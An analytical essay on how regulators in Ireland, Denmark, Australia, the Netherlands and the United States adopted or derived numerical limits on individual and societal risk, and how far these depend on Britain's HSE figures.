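Technica's work in the Netherlands followed a pilot study by another consultancy. Rijnmond, the local authority for the port area of Rotterdam, had commissioned the study of six installations to find out how dangerous its industry was. According to the Rijnmond Public Authority's *Review of Specific Calculation Methods for the Rijnmond Safety Study*, Cremer and Warner did the study, and the Battelle Institute then checked its models and mostly agreed with them. The full method took too much labour to repeat at every plant in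 the area, so Rijnmond looked for a cheaper one. Cox and Comer (1982), in *Development of Low-Cost Risk Analysis Methods for Process Plant*, reported Technica's simplified calculation, which relied on computers and a standard set of accidents.

Rijnmond wanted results as maps of individual risk around a plant and as F-N curves. Regulators set their limits in the same two forms, so a client who bought such a study would naturally ask next where to set the limit. Cox and Comer, who were designing a way to measure risk, did not answer that question.

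Their paper shows that assessments could share data as well as methods. They suggested taking the frequencies of leaks and ruptures from earlier studies, including an American study of reactor safety, HSE's study of the industrial area at Canvey Island and the Rijnmond pilot itself. They also wrote that the most important aim was to get the relative size of the frequencies right, with the absolute values as "a second priority". Relative frequencies can help an authority work out which of its plants is most dangerous, but it needs absolute values to judge whether a plant is above or below 1 in 10,000 a year. If several countries find that their plants meet the limit, they may all be relying on the same few failure rates.

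Technica also worked in Hong Kong, where homes stood close to oil and chemical stores on Tsing Yi Island. In 1989 it completed a reassessment of the hazards there, which the government had first studied in 1982. That July, a Legislative Council member asked whether the government had carried out the first study's recommendations and what it would do about the second (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 1989). *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020) dates the government's first risk guidelines to 1990. The limit for a member of the public was 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than HSE's general limit. So if Technica brought British ideas to Hong Kong, the government did not simply adopt the best-known British number.

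Technica probably reached its widest audience through the World Bank's *Techniques for assessing industrial hazards* (1988), a manual that Technica wrote. The Bank used it to assess proposed development projects, which could be in any country that borrowed from the Bank. By the Bank's description, the manual explains how to identify a plant's worst hazards and work out the effects of a toxic or flammable release. The description mentions no limit on tolerable risk. The evidence from Rotterdam, Hong Kong and Washington therefore indicates that Technica spread a way of calculating risk. A shared method makes it easier to borrow a limit later, but none of this evidence shows that Technica recommended HSE's limit.

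In shipping, people from one firm worked on the limits themselves. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), a paper from the association of ship classification societies, traces the process back to 1993. That year, Britain proposed that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, use "formal safety assessment", which means estimating the risks and costs of a rule before adopting it. The IMO approved guidelines in 2002 and has revised them several times since.

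Organisations that estimate risks soon need criteria for judging them, and staff at the Norwegian firm DNV wrote about what those criteria should be. Rolf Skjong of DNV wrote the chapter on evaluation criteria in the final report of SAFER EURORO, a European project on ship design. His chapter covered the individual risk to crew, passengers and people ashore. In *Societal risk and societal benefits*, Skjong and Eknes (2002) discussed the IMO's need for criteria and noted that explicit risk estimates were new to the IMO. A shipping bibliography on a Dutch government website, *References and bibliography*, lists Norway's 2000 submission to the IMO on risk acceptance criteria and a 2005 report by Skjong and two colleagues, *Risk Evaluation Criteria*.

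Skjong had therefore been working on maritime criteria for at least thirteen years when he and Spouge reviewed them for the European Maritime Safety Agency in 2015. That experience makes their finding that ships use HSE's numbers more credible. Their view that limits from other industries suit ships is less independent, because one of them had helped to develop that approach. DNV credits "influential work by HSE" for the common practice of dividing risks into three regions.

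Rimington, HSE's former director general, also explained the British approach to foreign readers. With McQuaid and the consultant Trbojevic, he wrote a study of Britain's experience with risk-based regulation, which a Dutch publisher issued in 2003. Trbojevic later proposed unified risk criteria for the European Union. A Dutch official who read the 2003 study would have had HSE's reasoning from the person who wrote most of that reasoning. This is a much better basis for adopting a number than seeing it in a table, but the number would still have been borrowed from HSE.

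The wish for common European standards was not new, and it was about competition as well as safety. Gibson quoted John Locke, HSE's director in the 1970s, who wanted them so that no manufacturer with a hazardous process would be at a competitive disadvantage. A common limit serves that purpose at almost any level.

### Tables of other people's criteria

A company or regulator that needs a limit often starts with a list of those already in use. The best-known list is probably in *Guidelines for Developing Quantitative Safety Risk Criteria*, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety published in 2009. The book collects criteria from around the world and advises companies on setting their own. Ireland's regulator is among those that have used it.

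Such lists save a lot of work, but they reduce each regulator's policy to a line or two. Cornwell and Meyer (1997) show what can get lost in *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*. The American consultants, speaking at a seminar of Petróleos de Venezuela, the state oil company, compared its criteria with those of Western Australia, Hong Kong, Britain and the Netherlands.

For Britain, they gave HSE's 1989 planning criteria of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They had defined individual risk in terms of exposure to a fatal hazard, but did not mention that HSE's figures were for a "dangerous dose", which most people would survive. They also left out HSE's general limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, although they cited the document that contains it. Someone who read only their list would conclude that Britain's limit was ten times stricter than it was. *Setting Multinational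 Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Baybutt, 2013), another talk by a consultant, gave the British figure as 1 in 10,000, which was also a genuine HSE number.

The Venezuelan company's own limits, from 1995, were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million a year, the same as HSE's two figures for workers. Cornwell and Meyer put them in a section about risk to the public, where the other upper limits were mostly 1 in 100,000, and did not say whom the company meant them to protect or where it had found them. The match suggests that the company may have taken its limits from HSE, but two matching powers of ten are weak evidence, and the company may have had its own reasons for choosing them.

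From these five sets of criteria, Cornwell and Meyer concluded that 1 in a million seemed to be the level "generally used" as the upper limit of acceptable risk. They also thought that the acceptable level was slowly rising. A later author can cite their conclusion as evidence of general practice, and it will carry more authority than any of the five entries, even though it contains no new evidence. But Cornwell and Meyer doubted that the world would ever have universal criteria, and told their Venezuelan audience that what was acceptable in London might not be acceptable in Caracas.

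Some lists of criteria also draw on earlier lists. Spouge's 2015 summary of DNV's work for the European Maritime Safety Agency cites HSE's 2001 document, the Dutch and Hong Kong rules, and "Duijm 2009" as the sources on chemical plants. "Duijm 2009" is probably the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, which is itself a review. A criterion could thus pass from a regulator to the Danish review, then to DNV's review, and then to Spouge's summary. DNV rightly went back to the regulators' own documents for Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. A compiler who doesn't check the originals will miss any condition that an earlier author left out.

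In a talk in Qingdao to an audience from the Asian chemical industry, Baybutt recommended that multinational companies borrow HSE's approach. He said HSE had developed it over many years, consulted the public at length and learned from inquiries into disasters. Those are reasons to think the approach is sound. He also said that other countries had adopted it, which is a weaker reason because every company that follows his advice adds to the number of adopters.

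He wanted companies to apply HSE's reasoning to each country's own figures for deaths at work and elsewhere, rather than copy the British numbers, because people in richer countries usually tolerate less risk. A company that did this would make a partly independent judgment, since the method would come from HSE but the result could differ.

A multinational has good commercial reasons not to set different limits in different countries. Baybutt pointed out that a company with laxer limits in poorer countries could be accused of exploiting the people there, and may face boycotts and a falling share price. He therefore suggested a compromise, with the same upper limit everywhere and a lower boundary that reflects local conditions. This looks sensible as management, but it means that one head office's choice will make the upper limit identical in twenty countries, and the upper limit is the number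 people most often describe as internationally accepted.

### What happens to the numbers in use

Consultants who check other people's risk assessments often find fault with them. Stanley and colleagues list several common mistakes. One is to divide the limit for one person by the number of people at risk, so that 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in a million for an accident that threatens ten people. Each of the ten should keep the same limit, because the number of people matters only for societal risk. Another mistake is to calculate the risk to a group and compare it with a limit for an individual.

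A third mistake is to apply HSE's limit for workers to each accident scenario separately. The limit covers all the hazards a person meets at work, but engineers usually assess one scenario at a time. If a plant has twenty scenarios that could kill the same operator, and the engineer compares each with 1 in 1,000 a year, all twenty could pass while the operator's total risk is as high as 1 in 50 a year. ICI had dealt with this problem in the 1970s by setting a separate, stricter target for single hazards. Companies that took the limit from HSE's document had to work out a share for each scenario themselves, and Stanley and colleagues found large variations in how they did it.

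These errors matter in practice because engineers use the targets to decide how reliable an automatic shutdown system has to be. A target that is too lax leaves the plant with too little protection, while an overly strict one makes the company buy an expensive system it doesn't need. HSE has noted that companies generally justify their targets poorly in such studies.

Stanley and colleagues were writing to correct misunderstandings, but they also make some mistakes about HSE's numbers. They write that HSE based its limits for individuals on everyday risks such as car travel, though HSE brought in traffic deaths only after it had set the public limit. They also say a risk below 1 in a million needs no further spending, when HSE holds that the legal duty continues. They know these numbers far better than most of their readers do, so if they can lose track of where a limit came from, an engineer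 who finds it in a company manual has little chance of knowing.

They also describe a practice that helps explain why British companies' limits resemble HSE's. Under BS EN 61511, a technical standard for automatic safety systems, each company is responsible for setting its own criteria. In practice, a major chemical site that does so usually has to show that its criteria are at least as strict as HSE's 2001 figures. A company can avoid having to defend a lower number by using HSE's. This probably accounts for most of the agreement between British companies and their regulator, and the agreement would be the same even if none of the companies had considered how much risk their workers and neighbours ought to bear.

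## How did regulators in other countries justify adopting the same numbers?

A British company can avoid a dispute with HSE by using HSE's limits. A foreign regulator has no such incentive, because nobody can require it to match the British figures. If it adopts them anyway, its stated reasons are good evidence of whether it judged the matter for itself. Officials may have had better reasons that they did not publish, but the published reasons at least show what they thought would count as a justification.

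Ireland is the fullest example. Its energy regulator adopted the whole common band in 2013 and published an appendix to defend it.

### The Irish limits

According to legalblog.ie's *Petroleum Safety*, a 2010 Act put the Commission for Energy Regulation (CER) in charge of safety in oil and gas exploration and production. Safety studies of the Corrib gas field's onshore pipeline had recommended the change. The Act required a "risk-based" framework, so the regulator needed a way to decide which risks were too high.

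CER's *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document*, published in February 2013, sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower limit at 1 in a million for both. CER described the limits as guidance but expected companies to abide by them.

Irish law already imposed the duty that these limits support in Britain. In 1999 the Irish Supreme Court applied the gross disproportion test from a 1949 English coal-mining case. An Irish oil company, like a British one, must therefore keep reducing a risk even when it is below the upper limit. Hartford's warning that the British framework may not transfer to other regulatory systems applies less to Ireland than to almost any other country.

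CER also specified whose risk to calculate, which many bodies that publish a limit do not. For the public, it is an imaginary person in the nearest normally occupied building, who spends nine-tenths of the time indoors and has a means of escape. If a fire could kill only people outdoors, that assumption divides the person's calculated risk by ten. For workers, the calculation follows their normal shifts, but CER would not accept a risk that met the limit only because of an unusual work pattern. Otherwise an operator could halve each worker's risk by employing twice as many people for half the hours, without reducing the expected number of deaths.

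### The appendix that defends them

Appendix D has the title "Justification of Risk Limits". For individual risk, it consists almost entirely of other bodies' limits:

| Irish limit | Foreign precedents that CER cited |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (workers, upper) | HSE's 2001 document and an HSE information sheet on offshore installations from 2006 |
| 1 in 10,000 (public, upper) | HSE's 2001 document |
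| 1 in a million (lower) | HSE's planning criteria, Dutch safety distances and criteria from Western Australia |

CER concluded from the agreement of three precedents, from Britain, the Netherlands and Western Australia, that a risk of 1 in a million "is therefore seen as an acceptable level of everyday risk". It named no everyday risk of that size and gave no evidence about what people in Ireland find acceptable. It did mention that Western Australia had consulted the public, which is the only sign in the individual-risk section that anyone had asked the people exposed.

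The two upper limits, the figures that can stop an operation, have even less support, since both come from HSE alone. Citing two HSE documents for the workers' limit adds little, because the same organisation published the second five years after the first.

The precedents for 1 in a million have a different problem, since they use the number for a different purpose from CER's. Dutch authorities use it as a limit when deciding how far homes must be from a hazard. CER uses it as the level below which an operator can make its safety case more simply. Ireland allows residents to face a risk up to a hundred times the Dutch limit, provided that the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. HSE's planning figure differs from both because it is for the risk of receiving a dangerous dose, not the risk of death.

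Planning limits can reasonably be stricter because stopping a development early costs little money, but that is also a reason not to use them as precedents for a licensing regime.

CER said that its limits were also consistent with practice in Ireland, citing the Health and Safety Authority, which advises Irish planners on chemical sites. The authority advises against a new site unless the yearly risk of death is below 1 in a million at the nearest home and below 5 in a million for neighbours who are not residents. The limit for homes is a hundred times stricter than CER's upper limit for the public. Appendix D gives the authority's figures but does not discuss this difference.

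HSE had supported its limit for workers with an argument about miners, roofers and other high-risk groups, and the Irish regulator could have tested that argument against Irish death rates. Ireland's oil and gas industry was too small to supply one. CRU's *Petroleum Safety*, a web page from the same regulator under its later name, lists only one incident serious enough to report to the European Commission, a 2018 leak of about 8 kilograms of gas that hurt nobody. But HSE's argument was about dangerous work in general, which in Ireland includes fishing, farming and building. Appendix D contains no Irish death rates for any of these, and it doesn't mention any other individual limit that the regulator considered and rejected.

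A new regulator with a small industry and the same legal test as Britain had good reason to trust HSE, which had been working on the problem for decades. CER said openly that it wanted to reflect the best international practice, had drawn on guidance from British and Australian regulators, and might amend its own guidance if international practice changed. A regulator that intends to follow other countries will usually agree with them, even after they change their positions.

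### What Ireland did with the rest of the British scheme

The guidance relies less on HSE for the monetary value of preventing a death. CER started from the Irish National Roads Authority's estimate of the cost of a road death, €2,060,099 in 2009 prices, and raised it to €2.4 million for 2013. It then converted HSE's figure to euros for comparison and got about €2.25 million.

CER also changed the multiplier that defines gross disproportion. According to CER, HSE advised a factor of 2 for members of the public at low risk, rising to 10 for high risks. The Irish guidance requires a factor of at least 2, and a robust justification for any factor below 10.

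The regulator explained this with an example. Ten people each face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a safety measure would cut that risk by a tenth for ten years. The measure prevents one ten-thousandth of a death, which is worth €240 at €2.4 million a life. The operator would have to spend up to €2,400 with a factor of 10 but only up to €480 with a factor of 2, and €480 buys very little safety equipment.

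A nuclear accident could expose far more people. If the same measure protected a million people, it would prevent ten deaths and be worth €24 million before any multiplier was applied. A low multiplier does less harm in that case, because the number of people already makes the benefit large. CER remarked in a footnote that nuclear power, which Ireland has outlawed, is the basis for part of the British regime, and that this explains some of the differences between the two countries' approaches.

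The footnote is about the multiplier, but HSE's upper limits also came from a nuclear document. CER did not discuss whether those limits suited a gas terminal. It could have reasonably argued that they did, since HSE had proposed the same limits for other industries in 1992.

There was also an argument against Ireland adopting HSE's limit for workers. HSE had partly based the limit on the risk of fatal cancer from radiation, which typically takes fewer years of life than a fatal accident. On a gas platform, most of the deaths the limit is meant to prevent would be accidental. The same number therefore permits the loss of more years of life in the industry Ireland was regulating than in much of the industry HSE had in mind.

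### A stricter line for large accidents

Ireland rejected the British figure for societal risk. For accidents that kill 50 or more people, CER set the limit at once in 50,000 years, compared with HSE's once in 5,000. CER's limit line has the same slope as the one HSE's inspectors used, so it is ten times stricter at every number of deaths. A second line, a hundred times lower, marks the level below which CER considers risks broadly tolerable.

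CER reviewed the criteria used around the world, citing the American chemical engineers' 2009 guidelines, and found a wide range. It tested its proposed line on oil and gas installations in Britain and elsewhere, and compared the line with rough estimates of how often accidents with many deaths had happened worldwide. It decided that the line suited Ireland and that companies could meet it.

This comes much closer to an independent judgment. The regulator considered several alternatives, rejected the best-known one and tested its choice against real plants. But the test was mostly about feasibility. A line that existing installations can meet won't close the industry, but it might still be too lax. Appendix D gives no results from the trials, so readers cannot tell whether the installations would also have passed a stricter line.

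The factor of ten also overstates the difference from Britain, because CER counts only members of the public and HSE's figure includes workers. Suppose the worst accident at a plant would kill 40 workers and 10 neighbours. HSE would count 50 deaths and allow it once in 5,000 years. CER would count 10 and allow it once in 10,000 years, which is only twice as strict. If the accident killed 50 workers and nobody else, the Irish line would not apply. CER pointed out the difference in who counts, but it described HSE's 2001 document as defining a whole line, when that document gives a single point.

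Near a group of houses, this line matters more than the individual limit that CER borrowed. If a single possible accident would kill everyone in a terrace, and nothing else at the plant threatens them, each resident's yearly risk equals the yearly chance of the accident. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, every resident is exactly at the individual limit. But the Irish F-N line permits an accident that likely only if it kills ten people or fewer, so for any larger group the figure that CER worked out itself is the stricter limit. The line used by HSE's inspectors would permit up to a hundred deaths at the same likelihood.

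UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the UK pipeline operators' association, explains that individual risk is rarely an issue on its own for major pipelines, because the conditions that raise it also raise societal risk. In its guidance for inspectors of chemical sites, HSE had likewise said that societal concerns often play a far greater part in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. The Irish regulator may have put its effort into the F-N line because it was more likely to affect a decision. If so, the regulator's agreement with HSE on individual risk partly reflects how little that number affected decisions.

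Ireland's two safety regulators disagree about large accidents. The Health and Safety Authority uses HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths as its threshold for advising planners to refuse a proposal. CER attributed this difference to their roles. The authority screens proposals near all the major chemical sites and can only advise, while CER decides whether a company gets a permit.

### Later Irish editions

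The limits began as guidance for oil and gas production, and the regulator then widened their use. *ALARP guidance for oil And gas*, a summary by the Irish engineering consultancy Byrne Ó Cléirigh, describes a 2016 edition of the guidance that also covers natural gas pipelines and liquefied petroleum gas networks. That edition keeps an upper and a lower limit for individual and societal risk.

CER became the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), which revised its main framework document in September 2022. The revised document, *Requirements of the Petroleum Safety Framework*, keeps the same structure, with individual limits for workers and the public and a societal limit for the public only. It contains no figures and no new argument for them, and refers operators to the separate ALARP guidance for the level of risk that counts as intolerable. The wording is firmer than in 2013. Operators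 now "must demonstrate" that their risks are below the specified level, although CRU still allows for exceptional cases. CRU expects most offshore installations to be too remote to endanger the public, so the 1 in 10,000 limit matters mainly for pipelines and plants on land.

It is less certain whether the numbers themselves have changed. UKOPA cites a December 2024 version of the ALARP guidance and reports that the value for preventing a death has risen to at least €3.1 million, again based on Irish road-accident costs, and that a multiplier below 10 still needs a robust justification. For individual risk, UKOPA's guide gives HSE's limits and no separate Irish ones, although it has an appendix on Irish practice. The Irish limits have therefore probably stayed the same, but a British trade association writing about costs might not have mentioned a change.

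Ireland's regulator, CRU, also belongs to several international groups of petroleum safety regulators, which share information and carry out joint research. These groups help a small regulator learn from accidents elsewhere, but they make it harder to treat later agreement among their members as independent opinions.

### Denmark: a foreign number and a local check

In a 2009 review, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency supported a risk of 1 in a million a year as the criterion for people who live near hazardous plants. The review offered advice on choosing a criterion and did not set a binding limit.

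The agency's first argument was much like Ireland's. It had looked at seven members of the European Union and found agreement on 1 in a million for the general population. It compared figures from the Netherlands, Britain and the Belgian region of Flanders. Germany did not estimate the frequency of accidents, and relied on fixed rules about which accidents to consider and how far away people should be. France sorted accidents into broad classes of frequency and seriousness, and Italy did something similar. The agreement was therefore among the places that had chosen to set a numerical limit on individual risk, and one of those, Britain, measured the chance of a dangerous dose. The agency itself reported significant differences between member states in criteria and methods.

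The review then went further than Ireland's appendix by turning to Danish death rates, after acknowledging that the discussion of individual risk had so far relied on foreign studies. Girls aged 6 to 12 have the lowest death rate, at slightly less than 1 in 10,000 a year. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency thought an added risk of 1 in a million, about 1% of that rate, was "sufficiently low".

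HSE had also compared 1 in a million with ordinary death rates, but it used the rates for men of 20 and 60. The Danish comparison is more demanding because it uses the group with the lowest death rate in the country. The common band's upper limit for the public, which Britain and Ireland apply, is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk that high would more than double a Danish girl's annual chance of dying, so anyone who accepts the Danish reasoning for 1 in a million has grounds to reject the upper limit.

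The argument is incomplete as a derivation, though, because it doesn't explain why 1% is low enough. If the agency had started with 1 in 100,000, the result would have been about 10%, and the review gives no rule for deciding whether that is too much. The Danish data served as a check on a number taken from other countries. The check had some value, since it could have shown that the number was absurdly high for Denmark, but it could not have shown that 1 in a million was better than the alternatives.

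The agency also considered whether children should have a stricter limit. It found that death rates did not support one, because they stay low until about the age of 30, so the protected group would have to include young adults. Even then, the statistics would justify a limit at most three times stricter. The agency accepted that the years of life lost when a child dies, or the normal wish to protect children, might justify more. A comparison with other countries leaves out arguments like these about what a society owes its members.

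The review also shows why a country that adopts another's number may not be adopting the same rule: different models can give quite different risks for the same plant. The Netherlands requires companies to use one software package, on the view that comparable results matter more than results that are correct in absolute terms. The Dutch limit of 1 in a million therefore applies to the output of a particular program. In Britain, HSE does the calculations for planning cases itself. A country that adopts the Dutch figure but lets each company choose its own model has a different rule, which could be stricter or laxer. The Irish appendix cites the Dutch figure without mentioning how the Dutch calculate the risk.

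Denmark, like Ireland, departed from its neighbours on large accidents. An earlier Danish project had proposed a line below which societal risk would be acceptable, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency found it between 10 and 100 times stricter than the Dutch and Flemish limits. For accidents that kill ten or more people, the project's "grey area" between acceptable and unacceptable ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year. Ireland's two lines have the same values for ten deaths. Appendix D doesn't cite Denmark, and the match may well be a coincidence, as both countries were choosing among powers of ten.

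### Australia: the numbers as an illustration

Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, oversees the same industry as Ireland's, and the High Court of Australia has confirmed the same English test from 1949. NOPSEMA's *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) adapts its key principles from HSE and the British offshore industry. It includes the familiar three-region triangle, with boundaries at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million a year.

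But NOPSEMA labelled that triangle an example, and followed it with a second triangle without numbers, which it called a more accurate picture of what Australian regulations require. Their sole requirement is to reduce each risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Numbers can be a "yardstick" for understanding risks and deciding which to tackle first, but NOPSEMA advised against using them as a single acceptance criterion.

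NOPSEMA gave two main reasons for not prescribing numerical criteria. Every risk estimate is uncertain, so most methods use broad ranges of risk rather than exact limits. Australian operators also have to consider further precautions even when the risk is already in the lowest region, so meeting a numerical limit can't establish that they have done enough. Operators may still choose numerical criteria, but NOPSEMA expects them to show that the criteria suit their own facility.

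These reasons would apply in Ireland too, where the duty also continues below the lower limit. CER wrote that the ALARP principle requires limits on tolerable risk. The Australian regulator applies the same principle without limits, so the principle does not require them, and a regulator that sets limits needs a separate reason for doing so. One possible reason is that a fixed upper limit protects people when an operator can show that every further precaution would be too expensive. The Irish guidance doesn't give this reason, although its limits would have that effect.

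NOPSEMA encouraged readers to consult HSE's guidance, but only for concepts and principles, because the two countries' safety laws differ in important ways. In Britain, for example, "good practice" refers to standards that the authorities have recognised as satisfying the law. NOPSEMA has given no standard that status, so an Australian operator who follows one still has to show that it is suitable.

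Citing HSE, as some dam-safety bodies also do, therefore doesn't mean adopting its limits. Someone compiling a table of national criteria could easily take 1 in 1,000 from the first Australian triangle and wrongly count Australia as another country that agrees with Britain.

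## Did the Dutch and American numbers arise independently?

The Netherlands and the United States had less reason than Ireland to copy Britain. By 1972, a consultant at a Dutch ministry was writing about negligible probabilities of death. An American agency chose 1 in a million for a regulation in 1977, eleven years before HSE published its limits. If any other country reached a British figure on its own, it was most likely one of these two. The only figure in the common band that both are known for is the lowest, 1 in a million, so their agreement would not support the two upper limits even if they had worked completely independently.

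### The Dutch argument from children's death rates

The Dutch government explained its choice of 1 in a million a year in *Premises for Risk Management*, a policy document it sent to parliament in 1989. It started with children aged about 10 to 14, the age group with the lowest death rate, roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. It then decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1% to that rate, which is 1 in a million a year. For everyone else, the same added risk is a smaller percentage increase because their death rate is already higher.

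This reasoning differs from anything HSE wrote, but its result depends on the choice of baseline as well as the percentage. HSE put the average background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year. If the Dutch government had used that baseline, the same 1% would have given 1 in 10,000, which is Britain's upper limit for the public.

The date matters because the number had already been circulating in the Netherlands for years. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, Van Trier told a safety congress in Amsterdam in 1975 that 1 in a million a year was generally accepted for risks people choose to take. Van Trier wanted a limit a thousand times lower, 1 in a billion a year, for risks imposed on people. Even if all of the country's roughly 14 million people had faced that much risk, about one death would have been expected every 70 years.

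Buschmann, a chemical consultant at the Ministry of Social Affairs, had proposed another figure in 1972, based on Dutch flood defences. After the flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people, the government decided how high to build the dikes by comparing the cost of raising them with the chance of a flood, and settled on one flood in 10,000 years for the coast. Buschmann assumed that a flood would kill about 1 in 1,000 of the people living there. Multiplying the two gives each resident a 1 in 10 million risk of dying in a flood each year, which Buschmann called negligible.

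This derivation owes less to foreign regulators than any other Dutch one, and it produced a number ten times lower than the one the government eventually used. Its weakness is that the flood standard depended partly on the cost of dikes, which has nothing to do with the cost of making a chemical plant safer. Dutch policy never brought the two fields together. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that the country's criteria for industrial accidents penalise large numbers of deaths more than proportionally, while its cost-benefit analyses for floods count every death equally.

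By 1984, Dutch specialists had seen proposals of 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. That year Zielhuis, an adviser on exposure limits for carcinogens, cited an American food-safety committee that used 1 in a million over a lifetime. The Dutch government also applied 1 in a million a year to carcinogens that damage DNA, a figure it took from its policy on radiation. The 1989 argument was therefore probably a defence of a number that officials already had in mind, and the round figure of 1% may have been chosen because it gave that number.

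If the argument determines the limit, the limit should have become stricter, because children's death rates have fallen since the 1980s and 1% of the lowest rate is now a smaller number. The Netherlands nevertheless kept 1 in a million when it wrote its limits for industrial plants into a decree in 2004.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency probably also took the argument itself from the Dutch and applied it to Danish statistics. Its local check, a comparison with the death rate of young girls, follows the same steps as the Dutch comparison published twenty years earlier, and the agency had studied Dutch practice.

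The Dutch handled risks to workers differently. In 1992 an advisory board of employers and employees had to recommend limits for carcinogens at work. The employees' delegates wanted workers to have the same protection as the public, 1 in a million a year. The employers' delegates wanted 1 in 10,000, which they described as the standard for safe industries. The board recommended both, with 1 in a million as the target for each substance and 1 in 10,000 as the level above which a substance should be banned. Both numbers were already familiar, but people with opposing interests had at least argued over them. Both were also stricter than HSE's limit for workers, 1 in 1,000, which is evidence against copying, though HSE's figure covers all the hazards of a job and the Dutch figures cover a single substance.

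### Similar results under different laws

Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared how Britain and the Netherlands regulate major industrial hazards. The two countries have very different legal and historical backgrounds, and Ale warned that criteria with the same numerical value do not necessarily mean the same thing. Yet Ale was surprised to find that the levels of risk and the use of land around hazardous sites were very similar in both countries.

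The warning applies directly to 1 in a million, which is an upper limit for new homes in the Netherlands and a lower boundary in Britain.

Similar results are more interesting, because they could show that two societies want about the same amount of safety whatever their rules. But they could also have more ordinary causes. The two countries have similar industries, and their engineers learned to calculate risk from many of the same studies. HSE's planning criteria are also much closer to the Dutch limit than its general limit of 1 in 10,000 is. If those criteria mostly determined land use, we would expect it to be similar in both countries.

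Ale's comparison gives little support to the British upper limit. If Dutch plants, which face a limit a hundred times stricter, are about as safe as British ones, then something other than the British limit of 1 in 10,000 must be keeping British risks down. The most likely causes are the planning criteria and the duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable.

### How 1 in 100 million became 1 in a million

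The American number originated in a government warning about cranberries. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised people not to buy any because some carried traces of a weedkiller that caused cancer. The department then asked the National Cancer Institute to help work out which levels of such chemicals were safe.

Mantel and Bryan, both at the institute, answered in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961) that nobody could prove a chemical completely safe. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%. Showing directly that a risk is below 1 in 100 million would take about 460 million mice, all free of tumours. They therefore proposed testing feasible numbers of animals at higher doses and extrapolating down to a dose with a very small risk.

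Extrapolating to a very small risk requires choosing that risk first. Mantel and Bryan assumed 1 in 100 million as an example of "virtual safety", and said the definition was arbitrary and could change with circumstances. Their subject was the extrapolation, and they needed a target to demonstrate it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a target for legal reasons. American law banned carcinogenic additives in food, but in the 1960s Congress allowed farmers to give carcinogenic drugs to livestock if tests found "no residue" in the meat. Rodricks, who worked at the agency as a scientist, describes the difficulty in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*. Every test has a smallest amount it can detect, so the permitted amount of a carcinogen depended on the skill of chemists rather than on how dangerous it was. A potent carcinogen that was hard to detect could be allowed at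 higher levels than a weak one that was easy to detect.

In its 1973 proposal, the FDA adopted the Mantel-Bryan procedure by name, along with its risk level of 1 in 100 million. The agency called that number arbitrary in its notice, according to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of notes on the official record. By 1977 the FDA had changed it to 1 in a million. Rodricks credits Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's general counsel, with proposing the new figure after long discussions with scientists, and says the choice was a matter of policy, not a scientific finding.

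The change looks like a hundredfold relaxation, but the FDA also came to use a different extrapolation. Critics had shown that the Mantel-Bryan method could underestimate the risk at low doses, so the agency turned to a straight line, in which halving the dose halves the risk. The example of the 100 healthy mice shows how much this matters:

| Method | Target lifetime risk | Permitted share of the tested dose |
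|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Bryan | 1 in 100 million | 1/8,300 |
| Mantel-Bryan | 1 in a million | about 1/1,100 |
| Straight line from 4.5% | 1 in a million | 1/45,000 |

In this example, the new target and straight-line extrapolation together permit less than a fifth of the dose that Mantel and Bryan would have allowed. Two regulators who both use 1 in a million can therefore permit doses that differ by a factor of about 40 if they extrapolate differently.

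### Officials who could not explain the number

Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, tried to find the origin of the 1 in a million figure. After an extensive literature search, she and her colleagues telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA, Greenpeace, former heads of the EPA and many others. No official at any federal or state agency that used the figure knew its basis or could point to a document that explained it.

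Some people guessed at where the one-in-a-million figure came from. One thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, another thought it came from pesticide law, and a third had assumed that "one-in-a-million sounded like such a nice phrase". Mantel said "We just pulled it out of a hat" when asked about the original figure of 1 in 100 million.

Kelly was a toxicology consultant who thought cleaning up waste sites to this standard wasted billions of dollars, and the telephone survey was informal. It is still good evidence that agencies used the number without judging it for themselves. An official who had weighed 1 in a million against 1 in 100,000 would probably have remembered doing so, or at least known where to find the record.

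Kelly's account is weaker evidence that the number never had a basis. Kelly called the number completely arbitrary, which is a fair description of Mantel's figure but less so of Hutt's. The notes on the rulemaking describe the move to 1 in a million as a deliberate choice, for which the FDA gave reasons in a 1979 proposal. The people Kelly telephoned had lost track of those reasons, as people often do with a number someone else chose more than a decade earlier.

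The FDA's reasons were not very demanding, however. *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*, a set of notes with extracts from the 1987 regulation, quotes the agency as finding a clear consensus that risks of about 1 in a million were insignificant. Some commenters thought that 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in 10,000 might also be insignificant, but there was less agreement about those levels. The FDA also wanted a level high enough for the drugs to remain usable. These were sensible reasons for a regulation, but they leave open whether a higher figure would have worked just as well.

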